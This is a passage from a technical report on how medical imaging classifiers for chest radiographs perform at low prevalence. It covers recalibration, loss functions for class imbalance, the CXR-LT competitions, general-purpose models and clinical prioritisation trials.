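For each weighting of misses against false alarms, the threshold given by the cost rule performs best. If a miss is only four times as bad as a false alarm, using the detector at Youden's threshold is worse than using no detector.

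A model can have a positive net benefit and still raise a very large number of false alarms. *Developing and Validating a Machine Learning Algorithm* describes a model that predicts opioid use disorder, which developed in 0.53% of patients. The model at first overestimated the risk, and its developers recalibrated it. At a threshold of 0.9%, it had a net benefit of 0.0026, about half of the maximum possible, which the paper calls substantial clinical value. That threshold flags the 10% of patients at highest risk, so for every 1,000 patients the model would raise about 3.5 true alarms and 96.5 false ones. The net benefit is positive only because, at a threshold of 0.9%, the calculation counts a missed case as 110 times as bad as a false alarm.

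### Correcting scores for a new prevalence

A model that is calibrated at one hospital gives probabilities that are too high at a hospital where the finding is rarer. Training on data with added positive cases inflates the scores in the same way. Bayes' theorem gives the correction. The odds from the model's score include the prior odds at the old prevalence, so the hospital removes those and puts in its own:

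New odds = old odds × [p_new / (1 − p_new)] / [p_old / (1 − p_old)]

Suppose a model calibrated at a prevalence of 50% gives a radiograph a score of 0.9, which is odds of 9 to 1. At a prevalence of 2%, the prior odds fall from 1 to 1/49, so the new odds are 9/49, or 0.184. The new probability is 0.184 / 1.184, about 15.5%.

| Score at 50% prevalence | Probability at 2% | Probability at 0.5% |
|---:|---:|---:|
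| 0.50 | 2.0% | 0.5% |
| 0.90 | 15.5% | 4.3% |
| 0.99 | 66.9% | 33.2% |
| 0.999 | 95.3% | 83.4% |

The correction for a prevalence of 2% subtracts 3.89, the natural logarithm of 49, from each radiograph's raw score z before the sigmoid step. AUROC doesn't change because the radiographs stay in the same order. A hospital could instead keep the original scores and move the threshold. To flag probabilities above 5% at this prevalence, it would set the threshold on the uncorrected sigmoid output at 0.72.

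In the two Dutch hospitals that Topff and colleagues compared, a pneumothorax probability of 50% from a model calibrated in Amsterdam would correspond to about 8% in Tilburg.

### When the correction fails

The formula assumes that the hospitals differ only in how common the finding is, and that radiographs with the finding look the same at both, as do those without it. A difference in case mix breaks this assumption. If pneumothoraces are smaller in Tilburg than in Amsterdam, the same score is weaker evidence in Tilburg, and changing the prior odds doesn't account for that. Different X-ray machines or labelling rules cause the same problem.

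Rafferty and colleagues found direct evidence that images differ between hospitals. They trained a network to identify which of four public datasets a radiograph came from, using only the pixels. Its overall sensitivity was 98.5%, while guessing would be right 25% of the time. Some of the clues were probably harmless, such as text markers in the corner of the image, but a classifier can respond to those too.

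*Automatic correction of performance drift under acquisition shift in medical image classification* instead describes a method that assumes prevalence has stayed roughly the same and adjusts a model's output for a new scanner. According to the paper, this assumption is reasonable for screening programmes with similar populations, but the method should not be used when the cause of the shift is unknown.

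Choosing the wrong correction can do harm. A tool with 90% sensitivity and 98% specificity flags about 4% of radiographs when 2% show a pneumothorax. Suppose it flags 8% at another hospital. Pneumothorax might be present in about 7% of radiographs there, in which case 77% of the alarms are right. Or it might still be present in 2%, with a different scanner lowering specificity to about 94%, in which case only 23% are right. Both cases produce the same number of alarms, so the hospital can tell them apart only by having experts check some of the radiographs.

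### Thirty tasks with a simulated shift

The standard demonstration of the prevalence correction in medical imaging is *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts* (2023), by Godau, Kalinowski and colleagues. They trained networks for 30 public classification tasks, from X-rays and MRI to endoscopy and microscopy. They tested each network on data with equal class sizes, then on samples in which the largest class was up to ten times the size of the smallest.

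Their workflow has five steps:

1. Estimate the prevalence at the new site, for instance from medical records.
2. Recalibrate the model for that prevalence.
3. Choose expected cost as the performance measure, using the new prevalence.
4. Set the decision rule that minimises expected cost.
5. Test the result on real data from the new site.

Temperature scaling, the usual method, is not enough for the second step. It divides all the raw scores by one number, which moves probabilities towards or away from 50% but can't lower them all together. Godau and colleagues therefore also add a constant to the raw scores. When they fit the divisor and the constant, they weight each class by its new prevalence divided by its old one. If a finding's prevalence falls from 50% to 2%, positive examples get a weight of 0.04 and negative ones 1.96.

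For a single finding, expected cost is:

Expected cost = C_FN × (1 − Se) × p + C_FP × (1 − Sp) × (1 − p)

Dividing it by C_FN and subtracting the result from the prevalence gives the net benefit, so the two measures always favour the same threshold.

Without recalibration, calibration error grew as the class sizes became more unequal, and temperature scaling alone didn't prevent this. The full method kept the error close to zero, even when the prevalence estimates were slightly wrong. Thresholds tuned on the balanced data were no longer the best for the shifted data. Recalibration reduced expected cost by 25% on average compared with the uncorrected models. Of 53 papers that had used the same datasets since 2020, only one explicitly mentioned recalibration.

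The 25% figure is not a forecast for a chest X-ray tool. The researchers created each shift by drawing a different mix of images from the same dataset, so the assumption that each class looks the same after the shift held by design. They also gave every error a cost of 1, which makes expected cost equal to the overall error rate. The most extreme class ratio was ten to one, whereas at a prevalence of 0.5%, 199 radiographs lack a pneumothorax for each one that shows it.

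### Seven networks on four public datasets

Rafferty and colleagues tested a real change of hospital. They trained seven network designs on each of four datasets (MIMIC-CXR, CheXpert, ChestX-ray14 and PadChest), set a threshold for each of six labels by maximising F1 on validation images from the same dataset, and kept those thresholds for the other three. All the radiographs were PA films. These averages cover the 28 tests on the training dataset and the 84 tests on another one:

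| Score | Same dataset | Another dataset | Change |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| AUROC | 0.88 | 0.63 | −0.25 |
| AUPRC | 0.65 | 0.28 | −0.37 |
| F1 | 0.74 | 0.31 | −0.43 |
| Sensitivity | 0.84 | 0.96 | +0.12 |
| Specificity | 0.71 | 0.17 | −0.54 |

Specificity changed most. On unfamiliar images, the networks flagged on average 83% of the radiographs that didn't have the label in question. A change in prevalence alone can't explain this, so the scores must have risen on the new images. Scores can also fall, as in the study by Chapagai and colleagues, where one classifier found a much smaller share of enlarged hearts at Stanford than at the NIH.

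In 44 of the 84 external tests by Rafferty and colleagues, AUROC was below 0.60, and no threshold can make up for a ranking that is close to random. They nevertheless conclude that the change of dataset harmed calibration more than ranking, because AUPRC and F1 fell further than AUROC. A ResNet50 trained on ChestX-ray14 had a specificity of 18% on PadChest and 28% on CheXpert, which suggests that the threshold was far too low on both. A new threshold would have helped a great deal on PadChest, where the network's AUROC was 0.88, but hardly at all on CheXpert, where it was 0.54.

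Recalibrating on local data also doesn't improve how well a classifier separates images with a finding from images without it. *Uncertainty-Aware Prediction Across Endoscopic Domains* describes an image classifier whose predicted probabilities were off by an average of 17 percentage points on data from a different source. Recalibration reduced the average error to between 2 and 4 points, but AUROC stayed at 0.72.

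A hospital that can see the model's scores should therefore check how well they rank cases before it adjusts anything. *Deep learning–assisted malaria microscopy with sensitivity-aware threshold optimization* describes a sensible order of steps for a new site. The site first freezes the model and splits its local cases into two groups, with no patient in both. It then recalibrates and picks the threshold on one group, and tests the result once on the other.

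### Passing uncertain findings to a radiologist

A tool doesn't have to answer yes or no for every finding. It can abstain on one finding, leaving that decision to a radiologist, and still answer for the others. Yesil (2026), in *AI Refuses Unclear Chest X-Rays to Cut Errors*, summarises a recent study that tested this on four findings. The system turns each score s into an entropy, a measure of uncertainty:

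Entropy = −s × log2(s) − (1 − s) × log2(1 − s)

Entropy is 1 at a score of 0.5 and falls to 0 as the score approaches 0 or 1. The system abstains when entropy exceeds a limit, which can be the same for all findings or different for each. When the system answered 70% of the time on NIH radiographs, balanced accuracy on those answers was 0.07 to 0.09 higher than without abstention, which cut the balanced error rate by 25–36%. Abstention also improved accuracy when the researchers trained a model on one dataset and tested it on another.

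Radiologists may have to review more than 30% of radiographs even if the system defers only 30% of its answers. If it deferred 30% of answers for each of four findings independently, a radiologist would have to decide at least one finding on 76% of radiographs. The actual share would be lower because difficult findings tend to occur on the same radiographs.

Entropy is also a poor guide for rare findings when scores are calibrated. A radiograph with a 5% chance of pneumothorax has an entropy of only 0.29, so a limit shared by all findings could let the tool answer "absent" with apparent confidence. Under the cost rule, the same radiograph would be close to the alarm threshold. Setting a separate limit for each finding reduces this problem, but treating scores near the working threshold as uncertain would address it more directly.

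Some models learn to recognise ambiguous cases during training. *AdURA-Net* (2026) reports that 95% of its model's confident predictions were correct. However, the model recognised only 47% of the cases labelled as uncertain and gave a definite answer for the rest.

Whether abstention helps also depends on the doctor who reads the deferred cases. *Assessing joint human-AI systems based on uncertainty estimation* points out that if evaluators count only the errors a model makes when it answers, never answering seems to be the best strategy. They also need to count the doctor's errors on the deferred cases, so the best amount of abstention depends on how good the doctor is. The emergency physician in Mardin missed about half of the pneumothoraces, so sending uncertain cases to that physician might have produced more misses.

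A few commercial products have a simple way to mark findings as doubtful. AZchest has a "doubt" category, and the Arterys software in *Diagnostic Performance of Artificial Intelligence in Chest Radiographs* draws a solid outline around a positive finding and a dashed one around a doubtful finding. Both products leave the decision to the reader, but the manufacturer sets the threshold for marking a finding as doubtful.

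### Tools that hide their scores

Recalibration needs the model's scores, and many commercial tools don't show them. Basar and colleagues had only hChestXR's yes/no answers, so they couldn't assess its calibration or test another threshold, although its specificity varied between hospitals at the same setting. A hospital with such a tool can use Bayes' formula to estimate how many alarms will be right, but only the manufacturer can trade some sensitivity for fewer false alarms.

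A coarse scale is more useful than a yes-or-no result. With AI-Rad Companion's grades from 1 to 10, a hospital could measure how often a finding was really present at each grade and use those proportions as local probabilities. The preset display hides grades below 6, so staff would need access to the hidden grades to count the cases scored just below the cut-off. For a rare finding, it could take years to collect enough cases at each grade.

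## Can training methods or newer models raise precision on rare findings?

Rarity can lower a classifier's precision in two ways. The training data contains few examples of a rare finding, so the classifier may never learn to tell a small pneumothorax from a skin fold. Low prevalence among a hospital's patients also reduces the precision of the classifier's positive results. Better training can make up for the shortage of examples, but it doesn't change the prevalence.

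Training can still raise precision if it increases sensitivity relative to the false-positive rate. At a prevalence of 0.5%, 18% of alarms from the tool with 90% sensitivity and 98% specificity are correct. If a better network halved the false positives at the same sensitivity, precision would rise to 31%. At a prevalence of 20%, the same network would reach 96%. A method that only makes the network flag more radiographs finds more cases but lowers precision.

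### How the main remedies work

A network learns by reducing its loss, a number that measures how far its scores are from the labels. The ordinary loss for chest X-ray classifiers is binary cross-entropy. For a score s and a label y, which is 1 if the finding is present and 0 if it isn't:

Loss = −y × ln(s) − (1 − y) × ln(1 − s)

At a prevalence of 2%, 49 of every 50 terms in the training loss come from radiographs without the finding. Each of these terms is small once the network gives those radiographs low scores, but their sum can exceed the sum of the few terms from radiographs with the finding.

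Weighted cross-entropy gives the positive and negative terms of the loss separate weights. *CLARiTy* (2025), a paper on a chest X-ray classifier, sets the positive weight to the total number of labels divided by the number of positive ones, and the negative weight to the total divided by the number of negative ones. At 2% prevalence, the weights are 50 and 1.02, so a positive radiograph counts 49 times as much as a negative one. Srivastava and colleagues offer a milder version that caps the positive weight at 10.

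Focal loss reduces the influence of radiographs that the network already gets right. *ReclAIm* (2025), which describes a system for monitoring medical imaging AI, gives the formula:

Focal loss = −α × (1 − s_t)^γ × ln(s_t)

Here s_t is the score for the correct answer, so it equals s for a positive radiograph and 1 − s for a negative one. The factor α adjusts the weight of the rare class, and a larger γ reduces the influence of easy cases more. With γ = 2, a normal radiograph with a pneumothorax score of 0.05 keeps 0.25% of its loss, while a pneumothorax with a score of 0.10 keeps 81%. *PulmoSight-XAI* uses γ = 3.5 for four findings that its developers consider hard, including pneumothorax and fracture, and γ = 2.0 for the rest.

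Asymmetric loss uses separate exponents for positive and negative radiographs and ignores the easiest negatives altogether. *Med-AR* (2026), which describes a model trained on radiographs and reports, gives this version:

Loss = −y × (1 − s)^a × ln(s) − (1 − y) × u^b × ln(1 − u), where u = max(s − m, 0)

Its settings are a = 1, b = 4 and m = 0.05, so a negative radiograph that scores below 0.05 contributes nothing to the loss. At a score of 0.20, a positive radiograph contributes about 16,000 times as much as a negative one, compared with seven times under ordinary cross-entropy.

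Resampling changes how often the network sees each radiograph. *Handling Supervision Scarcity in Chest X-ray Classification* repeats images according to the rarity of their findings:

Repeat factor = max(1, √(T / f))

Here, f is the share of training images with the finding and T is a chosen frequency. If T were 1%, a finding on 0.04% of images would get a factor of 5. Repeating an image adds no new examples of the finding, and it also repeats any common findings on that image. SMOTE (synthetic minority over-sampling technique) instead creates new positive cases by interpolating between the measurements of existing ones.

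Logit adjustment builds prevalence into training by adding a multiple of the logarithm of each class's frequency to the raw scores (*Improved Balanced Classification with Theoretically Grounded Loss Functions*, 2025). For a single finding with prevalence p, the equivalent is to add ln(p / (1 − p)) to the raw score during training and omit it when the model is used. At 2% prevalence this term is −3.89, so the network learns raw scores 3.89 higher than it otherwise would, which is the reverse of the prevalence correction in the previous section.

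### Higher scores without a better ranking

With unlimited data and a flexible enough network, all of these methods would rank radiographs in the same order as ordinary cross-entropy, because each still trains the network to give higher scores to radiographs that are more likely to show the finding. They differ in the score they assign to a given probability. The next table applies them to the hypothetical pneumothorax detector from the previous section, with an AUROC of 0.96 and 200 pneumothoraces among 10,000 radiographs. In every row, the detector flags radiographs that score above 0.50.

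| Training method | Score for a radiograph with a 2% chance of pneumothorax | Chance at which the score reaches 0.50 | True alarms | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Ordinary cross-entropy | 0.02 | 50% | 76 | 25 | 75% |
| Focal loss (γ = 2, equal class weights) | 0.19 | 50% | 76 | 25 | 75% |
| Asymmetric loss (settings above) | 0.36 | 15% | 131 | 173 | 43% |
| Cross-entropy, positive weight of 10 | 0.17 | 9% | 146 | 291 | 33% |
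| Fully balanced weights or resampling, or logit adjustment | 0.50 | 2% | 179 | 1,035 | 15% |

The detector is equally good in every row. The last row has the same results as Youden's index, and lowering the threshold of the first row's network would also produce them. Higher reported sensitivity for rare findings after reweighting may therefore reflect only a different operating point. AUROC or a precision-recall curve would show whether the ranking improved.

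Real training data are limited, so a method can also change the ranking. One way is to give more weight to both the positive and negative loss terms for a rare finding. This makes training emphasize features in the shared network that help with that finding, without shifting the scores. *Handling Supervision Scarcity* uses weights of this kind, based on (1 − β) / (1 − β^n), where n is the number of positive examples and β is 0.9999. In the simplest version, a finding with 100 examples gets about 64 times the weight of one with 10,000, which gets only 1.6 times the weight of one with 100,000.

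Class weights may also help little. *Improved Balanced Classification* cites earlier work showing that they stop influencing a classifier once it separates the training examples perfectly, and a large network can often memorise a few hundred pneumothorax cases.

Results from single-cell biology fit the distinction between shifting and ranking. *Rethinking Class Imbalance for Single-Cell Foundation Models* (2026) tested six loss functions for identifying cell types. On one dataset, logit adjustment found the largest share of rare cells, 68.5% compared with 64.9% for the next-best loss. But class-balanced loss ranked rare cells best overall, with an AUPRC of 0.734.

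### A benchmark that fell apart under audit

In *Leakage- and Label-Aware Benchmarking of Class-Imbalance Strategies*, Bui, Tran and colleagues (2026) tested models on 29,083 MIMIC-CXR radiographs from 10,479 patients, with labels for eight diagnoses such as pneumonia, fracture and lung cancer. The models used image scores from an existing network, health-record data such as age and blood counts, or both. The main measure was F2, a version of F1 that gives more weight to sensitivity. In the initial run, models that used only health records scored highest for every diagnosis, with an average F2 of 0.737, and the best oversampling method varied by diagnosis.

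An audit showed that these results came mostly from memorizing patients. The researchers had split the data by radiograph, so 77% of the test radiographs came from patients who also appeared in the development data. All of a patient's radiographs carried the same labels and health-record values, so a lookup table that only found a matching record and copied its label scored 0.717.

Many of the labels were also wrong. Each patient's labels came from a keyword search of the diagnosis codes for one hospital admission and were copied to all of that patient's radiographs, so only 36% of radiographs had labels from their own admission. "Lung cancer" matched a malignant tumour anywhere in the body, and only 14% of the patients with that label had a cancer that started in the lung. The code most often matched to "fracture" was for osteoporosis without a current fracture.

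Bui and colleagues then kept each patient's radiographs together in either the training or the test set and rebuilt the labels for each admission. They compared no correction for class imbalance with class weighting, random oversampling, two versions of SMOTE and two ensemble methods that balance the classes internally. In the new tests, separating the patients was enough to lower the health-record models' F2 from 0.791 to 0.280, slightly below the 0.282 for calling every case positive.

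The gains from balancing almost disappeared. Compared with no correction, the average change in F2 ranged from −0.002 to +0.006 with the original labels and from −0.010 to +0.004 with the rebuilt ones. None of the gains was statistically significant. The tests had little power, but with the original labels the upper confidence limits were at most 0.014. Balancing also made the predicted probabilities less accurate, raising their average squared error (the Brier score) by 0.02 to 0.08. For comparison, giving every patient the training prevalence as their probability would produce a total Brier score of only about 0.08.

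A diagnosis code can record a disease that the patient's radiograph doesn't show, so a second run, which used CheXpert labels for the same radiographs, is more relevant to X-ray findings. The run covered eight findings, including pneumothorax, pleural effusion and cardiomegaly, and balancing raised the average F2 by at most 0.005. Replacing the 11 ready-made image scores with richer features from RAD-DINO, a network pretrained on chest radiographs, raised the average F2 by 0.034. RAD-DINO's pretraining data included 97% of these images, though without labels, so that gain may be somewhat inflated.

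Precision was still poor. With the strictest diagnosis labels, the models that combined RAD-DINO features with health records averaged 41% sensitivity, 78% specificity and 11% precision, at an average prevalence of 6%.

The study didn't test focal or asymmetric loss. It also left the image networks unchanged and trained only simpler classifiers on their outputs, so it can't show whether balancing helps a network learn better features.

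### The CXR-LT competitions

Evidence on fully trained networks comes from CXR-LT, a series of public competitions on long lists of findings. The organisers rank teams by average precision, the usual estimate of AUPRC, averaged over all findings. This table gives the winning team's results in each round:

| Round | Findings | Overall | Common (over 10%) | Medium (1–10%) | Rare (under 1%) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
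| 2023 | 26 | 0.372 | 0.499 | 0.246 | 0.242 |
| 2024 | 40 | 0.281 | 0.567 | 0.263 | 0.136 |
| 2026 | 30 | 0.585 | 0.734 | 0.484 | 0.468 (0.1–1%); 0.826 (under 0.1%) |

The rise to 0.585 doesn't measure progress, because the data changed between rounds. The first two rounds used MIMIC-CXR with labels from reports, while the latest used the Spanish PadChest data and tested the models on labels that radiologists had reviewed. The lists of findings and their prevalence also changed.

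Comparing teams within a round is more informative. *Towards long-tailed, multi-label disease classification from chest X-ray* (Holste, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) describes nine teams from the first round. The top five all reweighted their losses, and the other four didn't. On rare findings, the reweighting teams had an average precision of 0.220 to 0.246, compared with 0.086 to 0.216 for the others. Average precision doesn't depend on a threshold, so the difference is in how well the models ranked images. Holste and colleagues see a clear benefit from reweighting. But the teams also differed in network design, image size and pretraining, and the best of the other four had oversampled rare findings in some of its models.

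Scores changed little after another year of work. In *CXR-LT 2024*, Lin, Holste and colleagues (2025) rescored the new round's top four teams on the 26 findings from 2023. The teams scored 0.370 to 0.373, compared with 0.372 for the earlier winner, although the test images were not the same. One team had generated 100 synthetic radiographs for each rare disease, and another had reweighted its loss. Both scored 0.136 on rare findings.

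Lin and colleagues also found a more promising remedy in better labels. On 406 manually checked reports, the rule-based software got 56% of its pneumothorax labels right, while GPT-4o, a general-purpose OpenAI model, got 87% right. False labels do the most harm when a finding is rare, so more accurate labels could help with rare findings more than a new loss function would.

*CXR-LT 2026 Challenge* (Dong, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports the latest round's results separately for each finding. The teams trained their models on 142,928 radiographs, and the organisers tested the models on 1,400.

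| Finding | Winner's average precision | Range across six teams |
|---|---:|---:|
| Pleural effusion | 0.82 | 0.59–0.82 |
| Cardiomegaly | 0.76 | 0.65–0.76 |
| Pneumothorax | 0.61 | 0.01–0.69 |
| Atelectasis | 0.53 | 0.20–0.53 |
| Nodule | 0.48 | 0.18–0.48 |
| Fracture | 0.43 | 0.07–0.45 |
| Mass | 0.13 | 0.03–0.13 |
| Hydropneumothorax (air and fluid around the lung) | 1.00 | 0.003–1.00 |

The perfect score for hydropneumothorax probably comes from a single positive radiograph. With one positive case, average precision is 1 divided by that case's rank, and the teams' scores of 1.000, 0.167 and 0.013 match ranks of 1, 6 and about 77. The winner's score of 0.826 for the rarest group depends heavily on results like this, and no other team scored above 0.381. The wide range of scores for pneumothorax suggests that it also had few test cases.

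At a fixed threshold of 0.50, the winner's precision averaged 59% across findings, but its sensitivity averaged only 30%. The third-placed team ranked radiographs less well but had the highest F1, with a sensitivity of 51% and a precision of 44%. *Overview of the CXR-LT 2026 Challenge* (Dong, Lin and colleagues, 2026) attributes this to a more favourable threshold. Three teams trained with asymmetric loss, but their average sensitivities were 21%, 51% and 52%, so the choice of loss didn't determine the operating point either.

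*Handling Supervision Scarcity* describes the winning entry, which combined reweighting, resampling, pretraining on MIMIC-CXR and averaging two networks. It also multiplied the score for each abnormality by √(1 − the score for "normal"). With a "normal" score of 0.75, a pneumothorax score of 0.60 fell to 0.30. This step can improve the ranking because the multiplier differs from image to image. The paper doesn't test the components separately, so the win is weak evidence for any one of them.

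*Loss Design and Architecture Selection for Long-Tailed Multi-Label Chest X-Ray Classification* (2026) compares losses on the same data and reports that LDAM-DRW consistently helps with rare findings. This loss sets a wider margin for rarer findings and starts reweighting late in training. But the team that entered the competition with it came fifth, and its model found only 6% of cases on average at a threshold of 0.50.

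### Learning from images and reports

Pretraining is another way to deal with the shortage of labelled examples. In the usual image-and-report method, one network turns a radiograph into a row of numbers and another does the same for its report. Training makes the two rows similar when the image and report belong together and dissimilar when they don't. Reports can therefore teach a network about abnormalities that no label list includes. Lin and colleagues cite an estimate of more than 4,500 distinct radiological findings.

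Such a model can score a finding without any labelled examples, which researchers call zero-shot classification. The winning CXR-LT team compared each image with several short descriptions of a finding and calculated:

Score = sigmoid(5 × average similarity)

Similarity ranges from −1 to 1. A similarity of 0.2 gives a score of 0.73 whether the finding appears on half of all radiographs or one in a thousand, so the score isn't the probability that the finding is present, though it can still be used to rank images.

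The 2026 competition tested models on six findings that were absent from the training labels. The winning model's average precision was 0.88 for scoliosis, 0.62 for goitre and 0.02 for infarction. About 71% of the test images showed scoliosis, so random scores would have reached an average precision of about 0.71 for that finding. At the fixed threshold, the model averaged a precision of 27% and a sensitivity of 10% over the six findings.

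Dong and colleagues suggest in their overview that image-and-report pretraining also explains the same team's win on the 30 known findings. But according to the team's own paper, it used a network pretrained on chest X-ray images for those findings and an image-and-report model only for the six unseen ones.

Learning from images alone also did better in a direct comparison. Tran and colleagues trained classifiers on features from RAD-DINO, which learned only from images, and BioViL-T, which learned from images and reports. Across 14 labels, average precision was 0.443 with RAD-DINO and 0.408 with BioViL-T. Combining them raised it to 0.467, so the reports added some useful information. Even with both, the rarest label, "pleural other", had an average precision of 0.104, despite an AUROC of 0.865.

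### General-purpose models and a balanced test set

General-purpose AI models can read a radiograph without special training for it. Chetla, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Models for Pneumothorax Detection on Chest Radiographs*, tested the May 2024 release of GPT-4o and a June 2025 preview of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They used 2,000 public radiographs, half of which showed a pneumothorax. The next table converts the results to a prevalence of 2% and, for comparison, adds a program that always answers "present".

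| | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Always "present" |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Sensitivity | 57% | 88% | 100% |
| Specificity | 71% | 28% | 0% |
| Precision at 50% prevalence | 66% | 55% | 50% |
| Precision at 2% prevalence | 3.9% | 2.4% | 2.0% |
| True alarms per 10,000 radiographs at 2% | 114 | 176 | 200 |
| False alarms per 10,000 radiographs at 2% | 2,842 | 7,105 | 9,800 |

Gemini's 55% precision for pneumothorax on a balanced test set is barely better than the 50% that flagging every image would achieve. A positive answer multiplies the odds of a pneumothorax by only 1.2, so at 2% prevalence it raises the probability to 2.4%.

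Chetla and colleagues acknowledge that the balanced set doesn't reflect real prevalence, but still suggest that Gemini's high sensitivity could suit triage. At 2% prevalence, it would flag 73% of all radiographs, leaving only 27% to move back in the queue. They also report its accuracy as 62%, although their counts give 58%.

Even a tool with 95% precision on a balanced test set would have only 28% precision at 2% prevalence. OpenAI and Google have since released newer models, and the error rates above may not apply to them. But any precision measured on a half-positive test set still needs to be converted to the prevalence at which the model will be used.

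### What a bare yes or no leaves out

Chetla and colleagues told both models to answer only 0 or 1, so each model has a single operating point, as hChestXR does for each finding. At 2% prevalence, every radiograph that Gemini flagged would have the same 2.4% chance of a pneumothorax. A usable score might have separated a few radiographs with a 30% chance from the many with almost none, so that a radiologist could read those few first.

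Models that write out their reasoning can have the same limitation. *Reasoning Visual Language Model for Chest X-Ray Analysis* (Myronenko, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes NV-Reason-CXR-3B, which generates reasoning about a radiograph and then a final answer. A program searches the answer for the names of findings and turns them into a list. The text may describe a small effusion as uncertain, but the list can only include it or leave it out.

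Developers can sometimes recover a score. If the provider gives access to the model's word probabilities, they can compare the probabilities of "1" and "0". They can also ask the same question many times and count the positive answers, but ten repeats give steps of ten percentage points, too coarse for an alarm threshold of 5%. Repeating the question is also of little use at the low-randomness setting that Chetla and colleagues used, because most of the answers would agree. With either method, developers would still need to calibrate the score against radiographs with known findings.

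Without a score, a user can only reword the prompt, for example by telling the model to answer 1 only if it is certain. That may reduce false alarms, but someone would have to measure sensitivity and specificity again for each new wording to know by how much, and how many more cases the model misses.

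## What happens when these outputs are used in clinical work?

A hospital can use a classifier to choose which radiograph a radiologist reads next, to alert the radiologist to a finding, or to report normal radiographs without a radiologist. In a reading queue, a false alarm only delays someone else's report, so the key number is the share of all radiographs that the tool flags. An alert takes up the radiologist's attention and may lead to a CT scan, so precision and the number of false alarms matter more. In automatic reporting, nobody corrects a miss, so the key number is sensitivity for any important abnormality rather than for one finding.

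### Moving flagged radiographs up the queue

Suppose a department has a batch of unread radiographs and reads the flagged ones first. If the tool flags a fraction f of the batch, the average wait falls by a fraction 1 − f for flagged radiographs and rises by a fraction f for the rest. At the four hospitals in Basar's study, hChestXR flagged 4.3% of radiographs for pneumothorax, and half of those flags were false. Reading the flagged radiographs first would still cut their average wait by about 96%, and would lengthen the average wait for the rest, including any with a missed pneumothorax, by about 4%.

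The benefit shrinks when the tool prioritizes every radiograph with any abnormality. *Prevalence of AI findings on Chest X-ray in patients with lung cancer* reports that software classed 43.0% of radiographs from general practice and 63.5% of those from emergency departments as abnormal. By the same arithmetic, the wait for a flagged radiograph would fall by 57% in general practice and 36.5% in emergency departments. Flagging fewer findings would shorten the priority list, but no single finding identified most of the lung cancers.

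*AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway* (Woznitza, Smith and colleagues, 2026) reports LungIMPACT, a randomised trial of prioritisation that covered 93,326 radiographs requested by general practitioners at five English NHS trusts. Qure.ai's qXR software analysed every radiograph, and whoever wrote the report could always see its marks. On randomly chosen days, the software also sent the worklist a notification for each radiograph it classed as abnormal, so that staff could report it immediately. The trial therefore measured the effect of prioritisation, not of having the software.

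| Median time from radiograph to | With prioritisation | Without |
|---|---:|---:|
| Report | 34.1 hours | 47.0 hours |
| CT scan | 53 days | 53 days |
| CT scan, if within 14 days | 8 days | 8 days |
| Urgent lung cancer referral | 14 days | 15 days |
| Lung cancer diagnosis | 44 days | 46 days |
| Start of cancer treatment | 76 days | 72.5 days |

Only the difference in reporting time was statistically significant. Many of the CT scans were unrelated to the radiograph, which is why the median time to CT is longer than the time to diagnosis. Scans within 14 days were more likely to be related, but they came no sooner either. For lung cancer diagnosis, the 95% confidence interval runs from 17% faster to 16% slower, so a gain of about a week is still possible.

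Prioritisation saved 13 hours in a process that took more than six weeks. Woznitza and colleagues suggest that the trusts had too little capacity to report immediately and arrange the next tests. In LungIMPACT, only 241 CT scans took place within 72 hours in the prioritisation group, compared with 236 in the other group. In an earlier, much smaller trial by some of the same researchers, radiographers reported the images immediately and sent patients directly to same-day CT. The median time to lung cancer diagnosis fell from 63 days to 32.

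Woznitza and colleagues conclude that hospitals should not include prioritisation when they deploy chest X-ray software for these patients. The evidence supports this well for lung cancer, but it doesn't settle whether to use prioritisation for pneumothorax in an emergency department, where 13 hours could matter a great deal.

### The pneumothorax alarms in LungIMPACT

qXR and the radiology report disagreed about at least one finding on 28,261 radiographs, or 30.3% of the total. Experienced radiologists and reporting radiographers then reviewed most of these disagreements. The table counts a flag as a true positive if the review supported it.

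| Finding | True positives | False positives | False negatives | Flags that the review supported |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Pneumothorax | 11 | 447 | 3 | 2.4% |
| Nodule | 1,306 | 5,783 | 343 | 18% |
| Pleural effusion or blunted lung corner | 1,935 | 2,827 | 284 | 41% |
| Cardiomegaly | 1,425 | 2,141 | 799 | 40% |

The 2.4% understates qXR's overall precision for pneumothorax because the table excludes radiographs on which qXR and the radiologist both reported a pneumothorax and agreed about everything else. This removes many of the easiest true positives but keeps every false alarm that the report contradicted.

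The counts still suggest that qXR's precision for pneumothorax was well below 50%. The 447 false positives amount to about five per 1,000 radiographs in the whole trial, which is a low rate, but for half of all the pneumothorax alarms to be right, the software and the reports would have had to agree on about 436 further cases. Pneumothorax would then have been present on about 0.5% of the radiographs, as it was at the general hospital in Tilburg. It is probably rarer among general practice patients. Among the São Paulo outpatients whom Gobira and colleagues studied, one in 1,470 had a pneumothorax. At that rate, qXR's precision could not have exceeded about 12%, although a single case is a weak basis for an estimate.

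The paper's abstract reports an actionable finding in 6,750 radiographs, or 23.9% of the disagreements, but this includes 1,756 radiographs that nobody reviewed because the trial capped reviews of some common and less serious findings. Reviewers found something to act on in 4,994 of the 26,505 radiographs they reviewed, or 18.8%. They recommended follow-up by the general practitioner for 3,077 of these and a CT scan for a nodule or suspected lung cancer for another 1,231.

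### More cancers found, and many more false marks

Screening programmes in Japan have two physicians read each chest radiograph. In *Can AI substitute the first reader in chest radiograph screening?*, Yoshida, Takamatsu and colleagues (2026) compared first readers with three programs from LPIXEL, a Tokyo company that employs some of the paper's authors. They measured detection on 1,847 examinations that the two physicians had referred for suspected lung cancer, with the expert second reader as the reference standard. They counted false positives on 5,784 normal examinations of people who stayed free of lung cancer and other chest abnormalities for at least two years.

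The last two columns show what the results would mean for 10,000 screening examinations if 90 of them showed a suspicious lesion, which is close to the programme's referral rate.

| Reader | Detection rate | False positives per examination | Lesions found per 10,000 | False positives per 10,000 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| First physician | 59.3% | 0.002 | 53 | 20 |
| Program A | 65.8% | 0.081 | 59 | 800 |
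| Program B | 62.5% | 0.065 | 56 | 640 |
| Program C | 77.3% | 0.147 | 70 | 1,460 |

Program C would find about 16 more lesions than the first physician and add nearly 90 false positives for each extra lesion. Program B, which LPIXEL had retrained to reduce false alarms, would add more than 200 false positives for each extra lesion, because it would find so few more.

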